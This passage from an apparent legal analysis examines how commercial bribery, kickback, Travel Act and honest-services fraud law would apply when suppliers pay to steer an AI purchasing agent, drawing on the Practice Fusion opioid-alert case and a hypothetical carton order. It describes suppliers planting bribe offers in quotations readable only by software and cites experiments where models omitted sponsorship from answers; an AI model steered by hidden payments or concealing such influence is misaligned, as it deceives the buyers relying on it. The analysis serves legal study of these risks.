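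Purdue and Practice Fusion started talking in 2013. One early idea was an alert to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped it in favour of one that would increase sales. Purdue was worried because doctors had become hesitant to prescribe high doses. In April 2014, a Practice Fusion salesman was warned in an internal email that using sponsors' money to influence clinical decisions had "legal implications", unlike running a marketing programme that displayed a banner.

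In 2015, Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. They left those figures out of the written pitch, and the sales team was to explain the return in person. "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal," one employee instructed. Another wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study".

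The contract took effect on March 1, 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data. Under the contract, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage doctors to prescribe Purdue's products, but both sides understood that the project was meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids.

Purdue's marketers helped design the alert, and Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids to the treatment options at their request. Two weeks after the contract began, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to start patients on immediate-release opioids instead. People working on the alert at both companies read that guidance and left it out.

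The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. It prompted doctors to record a pain score, give some patients a longer questionnaire, and then choose a follow-up plan from a menu. The menu presented opioids as equal alternatives to physical therapy and non-opioid painkillers.

At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids. It also said that these were the least effective of the treatments it had compared, with pain falling in only 39% of the patients who took them. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting had doubts and considered pausing the programme, but it continued. Practice Fusion left the programme's commercial purpose out of the materials it gathered for her legal review.

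Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. We can't tell from that comparison how much the alerts changed prescribing, because the later prompts appeared for patients in pain, whose doctors had more reason to prescribe opioids anyway. A replay of the carton order would be better evidence of cause. But Practice Fusion was charged with taking money in return for a recommendation, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the recommendation worked.

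On January 27, 2020, federal prosecutors charged the company with violating the federal Anti-Kickback Statute and conspiring with the drug maker to violate it, both felonies. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, these were the first criminal charges against a vendor of health-record software.

Practice Fusion signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but don't pursue them while the company meets certain conditions. It agreed to pay a fine of $25,398,300 and forfeit nearly $1 million. It also paid about $118.6 million in civil settlements covering thirteen other alert deals and claims that it had misrepresented what its software could do to get it certified. The company did not admit the wider civil allegations, and no court ruled on them.

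The agreement required an outside organisation to approve every sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. Practice Fusion's parent company, Veradigm (2020), reported that the oversight would last three years and the US Attorney's Office would choose the organisation. Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had not given the overseer enough access to information and witnesses, and had not replaced it after it resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement but accepted a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension, according to the Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022).

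Purdue, the payer, pleaded guilty in November 2020 to three felonies, including conspiring to pay kickbacks to Practice Fusion. In April 2026, the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* reported that a federal court had ordered the company to pay more than $5 billion in criminal penalties, which mostly reflected its much wider conduct in marketing opioids.

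### Why the case did not need a disloyal employee

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully take anything of value in return for "arranging for or recommending" the purchase of something that a federal health programme may pay for. The person who takes the money does not have to be the buyer's employee, agent or fiduciary. The doctors took no money, and prosecutors did not have to show that Practice Fusion owed the doctors any loyalty. It also made no difference that software delivered the recommendation, because Practice Fusion had taken the money to design it.

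The Practice Fusion case closely resembles version B. In both, a company supplies software that its customers trust, takes a seller's money, and builds the seller's preference into the software. If anything, the AI purchasing agent is the more serious case, because a doctor could ignore Practice Fusion's menu, while nobody at the chain saw the carton order before it went out.

The statute is much narrower than its resemblance to these facts suggests. It would not cover a purchase of takeaway cartons, because no federal health programme pays for them. It could cover a hospital's use of an AI purchasing agent to buy patient monitors, since Medicare may bear part of the cost. If the agent's provider took a supplier's money to steer that purchase, it could face liability under the statute even if it owed the hospital no duty of loyalty.

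Practice Fusion's agreement is also weak authority in court. The company admitted the facts and the violation, so no judge had to decide whether a contested case would have succeeded. Few companies leave emails as damaging as these. The agreement also does not establish that a software vendor is a fiduciary for its users. When the Department of Justice announced it, a senior official said that a vendor claiming to provide "unbiased medical information" should be honest with doctors. That reasoning is closer to the offence of selling a selection presented as disinterested than to the betrayal of a principal.

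### Who can consent for the chain?

New York, Pennsylvania and Texas punish the recipient only if the principal did not consent to the payment. California's offence applies only if the employer neither knew of the payment nor consented to it. The New Jersey and Colorado statutes do not mention consent, but it matters there too, because an agent does not normally violate a duty of loyalty by doing something the principal knowingly allowed.

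A company's consent must come from someone who has authority over the matter and no share in the money. The employee in version A cannot approve the payment to himself, and neither can a supervisor who takes half of it. A purchasing director might have the authority to let the provider earn commissions. If the chief executive is taking the money, directors with no interest in the payment should decide. A sole owner can simply agree. The consent must come before the payment, because the recipient commits the offence by accepting or agreeing to accept the benefit without consent.

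Under the Restatement, a principal's consent is sufficient only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the material facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover either a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction. Hawaii's company law has a similar rule, according to FindLaw: a director with a conflict of interest must disclose the interest and any known facts that an ordinarily prudent person would consider material in deciding whether to proceed. These are civil rules, but a criminal court would probably find them a sensible guide.

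For the cartons, adequate disclosure would state who pays the provider, how much or by what formula, and how the money affects the agent's choices. The last is the easiest to leave out. *AI Agents and the Law* observes that a user whose agent picks a seller with a side deal may never learn that a lower offer existed. The chain could reasonably agree to a commission of about 2.4% ($25,000 on this order) without realizing that it could lead the agent to pay 4% more for equivalent cartons.

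A line in the provider's terms of service such as "we may receive compensation from our partners" is therefore very weak evidence that the chain consented. It doesn't mention the suppliers, the amounts or the effect on ranking. The person who clicked "accept" may have had authority to subscribe to the software but not to let its provider take money from suppliers. A clear clause in a contract that the chain's lawyers negotiated is far better evidence.

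Suppose the provider changes its terms to allow secret commissions, and the chain's AI purchasing agent accepts the new terms with no human involved. The electronic-transactions statutes might make the change contractually binding. But the provider would have obtained consent from its own product, and nobody at the chain would have decided whether the arrangement was acceptable. A court should be slow to treat that as the chain's consent to a payment that would otherwise be a bribe.

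Even doubtful consent can help the supplier, because a supplier that honestly believed the chain had agreed to the commission is a much less attractive defendant than one that asked the provider to keep the money off the invoice.

In FindLaw's text of the Pennsylvania statute, the main offence includes the words "without the consent of his employer or principal", but the disinterested-selection offence does not. A provider could therefore get the chain's written agreement to supplier commissions and still commit the disinterested-selection offence if it kept telling the public on its website that it took no such money. To be safe, it would have to stop making that claim.

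### Commissions, sponsored placement and rebates

Many honest intermediaries take commissions from sellers. A provider that tells the chain it earns 2% from every supplier, and gets the chain's agreement, is not taking bribes. A uniform rate gives the provider less reason to favor one supplier over another, although it still earns more when the chain spends more. Different rates for different suppliers need fuller disclosure because they give the provider a reason to steer orders to the suppliers that pay it more.

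Congress wrote a version of this rule into the Anti-Kickback Statute. It exempts fees that vendors pay to a purchasing agent for a group of health-care businesses, as long as a written contract with each business fixes the amount or percentage. If the customer is a hospital, the purchasing agent must also disclose what it received from each vendor on that hospital's purchases. A restaurant chain is not covered by such a statute, but its lawyers could copy those terms into the provider's contract.

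Sponsored placement is harder to make transparent when software does the buying. A human shopper who sees the word "sponsored" can be more skeptical of the product, but the chain learns nothing from a label that only its agent reads. The flight-booking experiments suggest that models often fail to mention sponsorship in their answers. The provider should therefore report sponsored orders to a person at the chain. For the cartons, it could report in one line that a sponsored supplier won the order, that the supplier paid the provider $25,000, and that an equivalent offer was $40,000 cheaper. If the provider would be very reluctant to send that report, it probably doesn't have the chain's informed consent.

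The distinction in Practice Fusion's 2014 email between a banner and paid influence on the decision is a reasonable rule of thumb. An advertisement next to the agent's recommendation doesn't change the recommendation, so the chain still gets the comparison it paid for. A payment that changes the ranking gives the chain less than it paid for, and is lawful only if the chain has agreed to that.

The rebate in version E is the easiest arrangement to defend, as long as the chain knows about the money and receives all of it. If the provider collects the rebate, passes $15,000 on to the chain and secretly keeps $10,000, the $10,000 may be a kickback.

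The chain may also order cartons on behalf of independent franchise owners and charge them the full $10.40. If it is acting as their agent, the rebate is a payment to an agent, and the franchise owners are the ones who have to know about it and agree.

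## Using the Travel Act to bring a state bribery offence into federal court

If the carton supplier pays the chain's employee, a New York prosecutor has a clear case but may only be able to prove a misdemeanour, because the felony requires evidence that the bribe cost the chain money. The supplier, its emails and its bank records may also be in another state. The Travel Act helps with both problems by letting federal prosecutors charge a state bribery offence as a federal felony with a maximum of five years in prison.

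TRAC's *Interstate and foreign travel or transportation in aid of racketeering enterprises*, a page from a data centre at Syracuse University, reproduces the statute. A prosecutor must prove three things:

- The defendant travelled between states or abroad, or used the mail or another facility in interstate or foreign commerce.
- The defendant did so intending to promote or carry on an "unlawful activity", or to distribute its proceeds.
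- The defendant afterwards did something to further that activity, or tried to.

Bribery counts as unlawful activity if it breaks the law of the state where it takes place. The Travel Act requires a "business enterprise" for gambling, drugs and prostitution but not for bribery, so a single bribe is enough.

### *Perrin* and the meaning of "bribery"

*Perrin v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court case that opened the Travel Act to private bribery, concerned geological data stolen from Petty-Ray Geophysical, a Louisiana company that explored for oil and sold its findings. The data lost value if leaked. In June 1975, Duffy LaFont pressed Roger Willis, an analyst at the company, to steal some of it and promised him a percentage of the profits from exploiting it.

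Vincent Perrin, a consulting geologist, joined the scheme to interpret the data. He told Willis to get gravity maps from a firm in Texas. According to the government, Perrin chose an out-of-state firm because it was less likely to notice leasing activity in Louisiana. The calls to Texas and the shipment of the maps supplied the interstate element. Willis then went to the FBI and agreed to let it record the others. A jury convicted Perrin of conspiracy and two Travel Act violations, and he received a suspended one-year sentence on each count.

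The state offence was commercial bribery under Louisiana law, which covers a "private agent, employee, or fiduciary", much like New York's law. Perrin argued that this offence could not support a federal charge because Congress had used "bribery" in its common-law sense, which covered only the bribery of public officials. The appeals courts had split on this question. In *U.S. v. Brecht*, the Second Circuit had rejected a Travel Act charge based on New York's offence of commercial bribe receiving.

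Chief Justice Burger, writing for all eight justices who took part, ruled against Perrin. He explained that courts give a word its ordinary meaning unless the statute defines it, so "bribery" had the meaning it carried when Congress passed the Act in 1961. At early common law, only a judge could be the target of bribery, but the offence later grew to cover other officials, voters and witnesses. By 1961, 14 states had general commercial bribery laws, and 28 more banned corrupt payments in particular fields such as sport, banking and labour relations. Congress had also used the word for payments to railway staff and television game-show contestants.

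The Court also relied on *United States v. Nardello* (1969), where it had interpreted "extortion" in the same clause of the Act. Pennsylvania's extortion statute covered only officials, but the Court held that the defendants' conduct, which the state's blackmail statute covered, was extortion under the Act. The Court considered the clause clear enough after *Nardello* that the rule of lenity did not help Perrin. Perrin also cited an earlier warning that a broad Travel Act could turn "relatively minor state offenses into federal felonies". The Court replied that the warning came from a case with a very slight interstate connection, and that Congress had deliberately chosen to reinforce state law.

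### Does federal "bribery" require a human recipient?

*Perrin* held that the person who takes the bribe can work for a private business, but it did not consider a recipient that is not a person. Even if a New York court held that "agent" in the state statute includes software, the prosecutor would still have to show that the violation was "bribery" under the Travel Act. Under *Nardello* and *Perrin*, that word has a federal meaning that does not depend on the state's label.

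The federal meaning of "bribery" probably requires the recipient to be a person. The recipients discussed in *Perrin* are all people, including bank officials and college basketball players, and the Court said that members of Congress and the Act's drafters used the word to include "payments to private individuals to influence their actions".

A prosecutor could answer that the 1961 meaning of "bribery" is fixed but can apply to new things, just as courts now treat the internet as a "facility" in interstate commerce, although nobody in 1961 had it in mind. But the internet does the same job as the telephone and the mail, whereas software cannot gain from a bribe as a person does. The rule of lenity would also be a stronger argument than it was in *Perrin*, because no earlier decision supports extending the Act to bribed software in the way *Nardello* supported the broad reading in *Perrin*.

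Correa Gaviria and Gursoy read *Perrin* more broadly, as covering every relationship that society recognises as involving "special trust". The Court quoted that phrase in a footnote, from a 1960 draft of the Model Penal Code, as evidence of how people used the word "bribery", not as its own test. Even if it were the test, a judge would have to accept that a restaurant chain's reliance on its software involves special trust of that kind.

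Later defendants have also tried to use the federal meaning of "bribery" to limit the Act. In *United States v. Biaggi* (1987), the defendants argued in a New York federal court that the word excluded gratuities, which reward an official act without any corrupt intent to influence it. The judge thought it nearly certain that "no congressperson who voted on the measure ever thought about the question". Congress is at least as unlikely to have thought about AI purchasing agents.

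The federal meaning of bribery may matter most to state legislators. If New York made it a crime to pay for influence over software that makes purchases, state prosecutors could use the new offence at once. But the offence would not necessarily count as bribery under the Travel Act, even if the legislature called it bribery.

### The Texas hospital case

A Fifth Circuit decision shows how a modern Travel Act case works. Chief Judge Richman (2024), in *United States v. Shah*, upheld convictions over a $40 million scheme at Forest Park Medical Center in Dallas. The hospital was outside insurers' networks, and insurers were paying such hospitals very high rates. It paid surgeons to send patients there and disguised the payments as fees for marketing and consulting that the surgeons never did. An employee kept spreadsheets of the surgeries the hospital had "bought". (The court first ruled in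 October 2023 but withdrew that opinion, so lawyers should cite the replacement of March 2024.)

The jury convicted Wilton Burt, who helped run the scheme, and Shawn Henry, a surgeon, under the Travel Act, with commercial bribery under Texas law as the predicate offence. The same Travel Act violations served as the underlying crime for money-laundering conspiracy convictions. Burt received 150 months in prison and Henry 90 for all their convictions combined.

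Burt argued that he could not be guilty because the jury had acquitted the doctor he was accused of helping to bribe. Richman rejected this argument because the Texas statute also punishes anyone who offers a benefit that the recipient would commit an offence by accepting. The ruling does not help a prosecutor when the only recipient is software, because the doctor, unlike the carton agent, could have committed the offence.

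The court in Richman also repeated an older Fifth Circuit rule that prosecutors need not prove a violation of state law as an element of the federal crime, because the state statute only defines the unlawful conduct. Prosecutors must still identify a state offence, since the defendant must have intended to promote something that state law forbids. The rule could matter if the supplier wrote "there is $25,000 in this for you" believing that a purchasing manager would read it, because that supplier intended ordinary bribery even if only software saw the message. In New York, the state charge might be an attempt to commit a misdemeanour, while the Travel Act charge would be a felony. But courts in New York and Pennsylvania don't have to follow the Fifth Circuit's rule.

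The interstate element is now easy to prove. Henry objected that nobody had shown he used an interstate facility, but Richman held it was enough that his $30,000 payment passed over computer networks. The Act applies even if the whole transfer stays within one state and the defendant doesn't know its route.

In Henry's case, taking the money was enough to count as the later act. In version D, the supplier only promises money in its quotation. Emailing the quotation uses the internet, and shipping the cartons or sending an invoice would be the later act. If the agent rejects the quotation and nothing else happens, the prosecutor needs an earlier use of an interstate facility, such as an email between the supplier's sales staff about the plan, so that sending the quotation could be the later act.

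### The carton purchase under New York and Pennsylvania law

If the supplier is in Pennsylvania and sends its quotation from there to the chain in New York, prosecutors could try to use either state's law as the predicate. (Working out where the bribery took place is harder if the agent runs on a cloud server in a third state.) The table gives the likely results.

| Version | New York predicate | Pennsylvania predicate |
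|---|---|---|
| A: employee paid | Yes | Yes |
| B: provider paid | Only if the provider was the chain's agent or fiduciary | The same, or if the provider publicly claimed to choose impartially |
| C: wallet, and no person took the money as a bribe | Probably not | No |
| D: supplier knew that software would read the promise | Probably not, though arguable | No |
| D: supplier expected a human reader | Probably yes | Probably yes |

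The Act helps prosecutors most in version A. The New York misdemeanour is a sufficient predicate, so they can charge a federal felony without proving that the bribe cost the chain more than $250 or that the agent would otherwise have bought the cheaper cartons. A replay of the purchase would still be useful evidence, mainly for sentencing and for explaining the scheme to a jury.

The two states differ most clearly in version B. If the provider advertises neutral comparisons but is not the chain's agent, Pennsylvania has a predicate offence but New York does not. The Pennsylvania offence is taking money to influence a selection presented as disinterested. The defence could object that this is not "bribery" in the federal sense, because it doesn't require the betrayal of an employer or principal. *Perrin* makes that objection difficult because the Court's list of commercial bribery statutes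 includes the Pennsylvania section that contains this offence. Game-show contestants are not normally the broadcaster's agents either.

In version C, the Act helps the prosecutor only if investigators can trace the wallet to a person or company that took the money as a bribe. In version D, New York's broader wording gives the prosecutor an argument that is unavailable under Pennsylvania law, but the payment would still have to fall within the federal meaning of "bribery". A supplier that knew it was dealing with software would therefore have a strong defence to the federal charge in both states.

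### An alternative to honest-services fraud

Correa Gaviria and Gursoy argue that the Travel Act can replace honest-services fraud in many commercial bribery cases. They wrote in 2024, after the Supreme Court's *Percoco* decision and a trial judge's ruling for Hernán Lopez in the FIFA case made it less clear which duties honest-services fraud protects. The Travel Act largely avoids that problem because it relies on a state statute that lists who can be bribed.

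The main example is *United States v. Welch* (2003), which arose from Salt Lake City's bid for the 2002 Winter Olympics. Prosecutors accused members of the bid committee of bribing members of the International Olympic Committee (IOC), and used Utah's commercial bribery law as the predicate for the Travel Act charges. The defence argued that, under Swiss law, IOC members were not the IOC's agents or fiduciaries. The Tenth Circuit treated that relationship as a question of fact for the jury, guided by common-law agency principles.

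The argument is convincing when the recipient is human. New York's statute names employees, so a prosecutor in version A does not have to argue about which fiduciary duties federal law recognises. *Welch* could also help in version B, because it suggests that a jury should decide whether the provider had agreed to act for the chain and under its control. It is much less useful for arguing that the software itself is an agent, because whether a program can be an agent at all is a question of law that a judge would probably decide before a jury heard any evidence.

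The Act's five-year maximum sentence is a quarter of the usual maximum for wire fraud, and prosecutors cannot use it for private bribery in a state that has not made the conduct a crime. But they can sometimes charge it alongside honest-services fraud. In *United States v. Shen Zhen New World I, LLC*, Sanchez (2024) affirmed a property developer's convictions on three honest-services counts and four Travel Act counts, though that case was not about commercial bribery.

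### Justice Department practice in 2025 and 2026

Travel Act prosecutions are rare. TRAC counts 28 prosecutions and 17 convictions under the Act in fiscal year 2026 through June. Those figures cover every type of unlawful activity, including drugs and gambling, so commercial bribery can account for only some of them.

Recent purchasing cases suggest that prosecutors often choose charges other than the Travel Act. In January 2026, they charged a former NATO procurement official and a contractor each with conspiracy and four counts of wire fraud over an alleged bribery scheme involving military construction (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The Department of Justice's *U.S. v. James Briar* lists two 2025 guilty pleas to conspiracy to pay kickbacks in an investigation of companies that sell IT equipment to the federal government. One of those defendants also admitted violating the Anti-Kickback Act,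 which covers federal contracts and is separate from the health-care statute in the Practice Fusion case.

Federal prosecutors still pursue bribery in private purchasing, however. MLex's *Ex-CEO of Subway restaurant supply cooperative, brother charged in US bribery case* describes charges in Miami over an alleged decades-long scheme that cost sandwich-shop owners more than $80 million. The alleged corruption involved a human executive rather than an AI agent, but the victims are in much the same position as the carton chain.

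Foreign bribery cases gave prosecutors a reason to add private bribery charges against companies such as Control Components. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2026* (2026) describes a relatively slow pace of foreign bribery enforcement in the first quarter of 2026, as in 2025, so prosecutors probably now have fewer chances to combine the two kinds of charge.

Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported in November that a new group would coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Smalley quotes the department's December guidance on compliance programmes as saying that it "creates no new legal obligations", so the guidance cannot supply a missing predicate offence.

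The guidance could matter if the supplier's own AI sales software wrote the promise of $25,000 without any employee knowing. The Travel Act requires intent to promote bribery, and under the guidance prosecutors would look for a manager who took part willfully or was willfully blind. A manager might be willfully blind, for example, by reading complaints about such promises and leaving the software running.

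## Honest-services fraud after Skilling

Honest-services fraud carries a maximum of twenty years in prison. Unlike a Travel Act charge, it does not depend on a state bribery offence, at least in New York's federal courts. A prosecutor must prove a scheme in which someone who owes the victim a fiduciary duty breaks it for a bribe or kickback. In the carton purchase, the prosecutor must identify whose honest services the restaurant chain was entitled to and lost.

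### *McNally* and the reply from Congress

Congress passed the mail fraud statute in 1872. After a 1909 amendment, it covered any "scheme or artifice to defraud, or for obtaining money or property" by false promises. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Gleeson, Sarratt and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the courts of appeals read the "or" before "for obtaining" as separating two kinds of scheme. Under that reading, a person could also defraud someone of an intangible right, such as an employer's right to an employee's honest work.

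Prosecutors mostly used this theory against corrupt officials, but courts also applied it to private employees. One early case described by the Federalist Society closely resembles version A of the carton purchase. An employee bought from vendors at reasonable rates but took a kickback, and this was fraud even though the employer had not overpaid.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the theory in 1987 in *McNally v. United States*. A Kentucky official had helped choose the state's insurance agent and arranged for companies he partly controlled to receive some of the commissions. Between 1975 and 1979, the agent passed $851,000 to other agencies. Prosecutors did not allege that Kentucky had paid more or received worse insurance. The Court held that the mail fraud statute protected only property, and that Congress must "speak more clearly" to go further.

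Congress responded in 1988 with 18 U.S.C. § 1346, a single sentence that extends mail and wire fraud to schemes "to deprive another of the intangible right of honest services". It does not specify who owes honest services, which law creates the duty or what breaches it.

Courts had to fill those gaps. The main attempt by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit was *United States v. Rybicki* (2003), which the court summarised in *United States v. Lopez* (2025), a ruling in the FIFA bribery case. In *Rybicki*, lawyers had paid insurance companies' claims adjusters to speed up their clients' settlements, although the companies had written policies against accepting gifts. The court upheld the lawyers' convictions and said the offence requires a relationship with a duty of loyalty "comparable to that owed by employees to employers".

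### What *Skilling* kept

Jeffrey Skilling was the chief executive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Prosecutors accused him of misrepresenting its finances and so depriving Enron and its shareholders of his honest services. He had profited through his salary, bonuses and share sales, but nobody had bribed him. He argued that § 1346 was unconstitutionally vague. A criminal statute is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that it encourages arbitrary prosecutions.

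The Supreme Court accepted that the argument had force, because the decisions before *McNally* were inconsistent. But the great majority of them involved people who had taken bribes or kickbacks in violation of a fiduciary duty, which the Court thought had always obviously been honest-services fraud. In June 2010, it limited § 1346 to those cases to avoid striking the statute down, and held that Skilling had not committed honest-services fraud.

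The Congressional Research Service's *Deprivation of Honest Services* notes that Skilling and two other defendants before the Court each proposed a different limit on honest-services fraud: private gain, a violation of state law, or foreseeable harm. If the Court had chosen foreseeable harm, the chain's $40,000 overpayment would be central to the case. Under the rule it adopted, a kickback to the chain's buyer is enough even if the buyer chose the cheapest cartons on the market.

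The Court also excluded "undisclosed self-dealing", in which an employee secretly acts for his own financial benefit while claiming to serve his employer. Suppose the provider secretly owns the carton supplier and configures the chain's AI purchasing agent to favour that supplier. The chain overpays just as it does in version B, where the supplier pays the provider $25,000. But no outsider has bribed the provider, so this is not honest-services fraud, though it may be another kind of fraud.

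Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Kennedy, would have declared the statute void. As Gleeson and colleagues point out, he objected that limiting it to bribes and kickbacks did not resolve the most basic uncertainty, because the Court had not explained what kind of fiduciary the recipient must be. It is therefore unclear whether a bribed AI agent would qualify.

### What prosecutors must now prove

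For a commercial bribe, a charge of honest-services wire fraud requires proof of:

- a fiduciary duty that the intended recipient owes to the victim
- a scheme to have the recipient break that duty in return for a bribe or kickback
- an intent to deceive the victim, usually by hiding the payment
- materiality, meaning that the deception could influence the victim's decisions
- the use of interstate wires, such as email, to carry out the scheme (mail fraud requires the mail or a private carrier instead).

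The payer does not have to owe the victim a duty. The defendants in *Rybicki* were the lawyers who paid, and the carton supplier would be in the same position.

The scheme also does not have to succeed. If the supplier emails "there is $25,000 in this for you" to the chain's purchasing manager, intending that the manager keep it secret, the federal offence can be complete once the email crosses a state line, even if only the AI agent reads it.

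Deception is harder to prove in the usual form of version D, where the supplier knows that software will read its quotation. The supplier could argue that it hid nothing from the chain, because the promise of $25,000 is in the chain's own inbox and any employee who opened the document would see it. That argument fails if the supplier formatted the promise so that software could read it but people could not.

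The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that materiality is an element of mail and wire fraud. It is seldom hard to prove when an employee has taken a secret payment. A chain that learned its employee had taken $25,000 from a supplier would at least check what the employee had done to the purchasing settings. As under the Travel Act, the prosecutor doesn't need a replay showing that the payment changed the order.

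The wire requirement can defeat a prosecution, even though it looks like a formality. In *United States v. O'Donovan* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit vacated honest-services convictions because the trial judge had wrongly admitted the only evidence of this element. A prosecutor in the carton case should be able to avoid that risk by relying on several records, such as the emailed quotation, the bank transfer and the change to the agent's settings on the provider's servers.

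### *Percoco* and the chain's reliance on its software

A prosecutor might argue that the carton agent owes a duty because it controls the chain's carton purchases and the chain relies on it completely. In *Percoco v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a duty based on very similar facts about a human being.

Joseph Percoco, a former senior aide to New York's governor, took money to help a property developer with a state agency while he was running the governor's re-election campaign and held no public office. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Tosses NY Corruption Convictions*, the trial judge told the jury that Percoco owed the public his honest services if he "dominated and controlled any governmental business" and people in government "actually relied on him" because of a special relationship. The test came from a 1982 decision about a political party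 chairman who had great influence over officials.

All nine justices agreed that the instruction was wrong, and the majority found it too vague. Lobbyists and political advisers may greatly influence officials who rely on them, and the instruction gave the jury no clear way to tell which of them owed the public a duty. Under the ruling, a private person can still take on such a duty by agreeing to act as the government's agent. But, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, the duty must be defined with "the clarity typical of criminal statutes".

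The carton agent would easily pass the rejected test, but passing it establishes little. A business may also use a stock-forecasting program to set its order quantities, and rely on it just as heavily. If control and reliance created a fiduciary duty, that program would owe one too.

The prosecutor could try to distinguish *Percoco* on two grounds. New York State never gave Percoco his informal power, whereas the chain deliberately gave the software a buyer's job. *Percoco* also concerned duties to the public, and the Second Circuit later stressed that the decision did not address commercial relationships. But the Second Circuit also concluded that a test of control or reliance cannot establish the relationship that § 1346 requires. By delegating its buying, the chain showed that it wanted loyal service, but not that anyone had promised to provide it.

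### *United States v. Lopez*

The FIFA case tested how far *Percoco* applied to private business. Full Play, a South American sports marketing company, had bribed the presidents of six national football federations for the rights to matches. Prosecutors accused Hernán Lopez, an executive at Twenty-First Century Fox, of protecting bribes for the rights to a separate tournament. A jury convicted both in March 2023. Judge Pamela Chen acquitted them that September because she read *Percoco* and another Supreme Court decision of the same day as reasons not to apply § 1346 to a foreign employee's duty to a foreign employer, which no case before *McNally* had done.

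In July 2025, the Second Circuit reversed her ruling. It confirmed that breach of a fiduciary duty is an element of the offence, and treated employment as the standard example of a relationship that creates such a duty. It held that prosecutors do not need an earlier case with identical facts. A court should instead consider the conduct, the people involved, the place and the duty separately, and ask whether any of them takes the scheme outside the statute.

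The duty in *Lopez* came from the officials' relationships with their organisations. FIFA's code of ethics, which called for "absolute loyalty" and banned bribes, helped show what that duty required. The court denied that this made every breach of company policy a crime, and left juries to decide on the facts whether a fiduciary relationship existed.

This method spares a prosecutor with unusual facts from having to find an identical precedent, but it helps less with an AI agent because the prosecutor still needs a fiduciary. Version D involves an offer of money for an order, an ordinary defendant (the supplier), and conduct in the United States. The argument fails on the duty element because the Second Circuit had in mind employees or people in similar positions.

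### The dismissal and what remains of the opinion

Lopez and Full Play asked the Supreme Court to hear their cases. In December 2025, Sauer and Laing's *Brief for the United States* asked the Court to vacate the judgment so that the trial court could dismiss the charges. The government now considered dismissal "in the interests of justice". According to Bloomberg Government's *World Cup Bribery Convictions at Risk as US Wins Dismissals* (2026), Solicitor General John Sauer had in effect ordered the dismissal over the Brooklyn prosecutors' objection.

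The Supreme Court vacated the Second Circuit's judgment on January 12, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *FIFA Bribery, Money Laundering Ruling Vacated by Supreme Court* (2026) reported. The Court did not decide whether the ruling was correct. Judge Chen then asked the government seven questions, including whether she could still consider the Second Circuit's reasoning.

The U.S. Department of Justice replied in a March 12 letter, *United States v. Hernan Lopez and Full Play Group* (2026). It argued that the opinion was no longer binding but that the judge could consider its reasoning, as with any other non-binding authority. It also noted that it had not confessed error, meaning it had never conceded that the Second Circuit was wrong.

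On May 27, Chen dismissed the indictment. The US attorney, Joseph Nocella, had told her that the case did not fit the administration's priorities, which he listed as terrorism, national security, drugs, human trafficking and violent gangs. According to the Associated Press' *Federal judge drops charges against ex-Fox executive in soccer corruption case*, she said her decision was not based "in any way" on her earlier acquittal. Four other defendants in the FIFA cases had also asked her to throw out their convictions, and she said she would consider their requests.

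A prosecutor can therefore quote *Lopez* for its reasoning, but a judge is free to ignore it. The defence has no better authority, since Chen's 2023 ruling never bound any other court and concerned foreign employers. *Rybicki* still binds federal trial courts in New York, as do later Second Circuit decisions that treat bribe-taking by an employee as a core example of the offence. The loss of *Lopez* hardly matters if the supplier paid the chain's employee. It matters more in version B, or in any attempt to treat the software as a fiduciary, because the prosecutor would have no close precedent and would want to argue that none is needed.

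### Must the bribe break another law?

The Supreme Court left unanswered the question that Sauer and Laing put first among the issues in the case, whether honest-services fraud is limited to bribery that "a separate positive law" prohibits. This question also affects ordinary commercial bribery. Positive law here means a rule that a government has enacted or recognised, such as New York's commercial bribery statute, as opposed to a company's own code.

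Full Play Group (2025) had concerned a slightly different question, whether prosecutors can rely on a breach of a private code without proving that the duty behind it has the force of law. A payment can meet either requirement without the other. For example, an employee who takes a kickback in a state with no commercial bribery offence breaches a duty that the civil courts would enforce, but may not break any separate bribery law.

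In *United States v. Bahel* (2011), a case about a United Nations official, the Second Circuit held that prosecutors do not have to prove a violation of local law. It applied the same rule in *Lopez*. *Bahel* is still good law in New York, although the Supreme Court could disagree.

Version A would probably satisfy either requirement, because the employee breaks both New York's bribery statute and a common-law duty of loyalty. The state offence may be only a misdemeanour, but in *United States v. Brumley*, decided before *Skilling*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected the argument that conduct amounting at worst to a state misdemeanour could not be honest-services fraud.

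Requiring honest-services fraud to have a basis in separate positive law would hinder prosecutors most in states without a commercial bribery statute. Prosecutors there already lack the usual predicate for a Travel Act charge, and they could lose honest-services fraud too. In other states, the two federal charges would cover much the same private bribes, but honest-services fraud carries a much longer maximum sentence.

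### Whose honest services did the chain lose?

In version A, the chain lost the honest services of the employee who configured the agent. If the employee's job included maintaining the agent's settings, the chain was entitled to have that work done honestly, even though the agent picked the supplier.

The same theory covers an engineer at the provider who secretly takes the supplier's money and changes the ranking rules. Here the victim is the provider, as the engineer's employer. A federal prosecutor does not have to prove the economic harm that complicates New York's felony charge, because the provider can lose the engineer's honest services without losing money.

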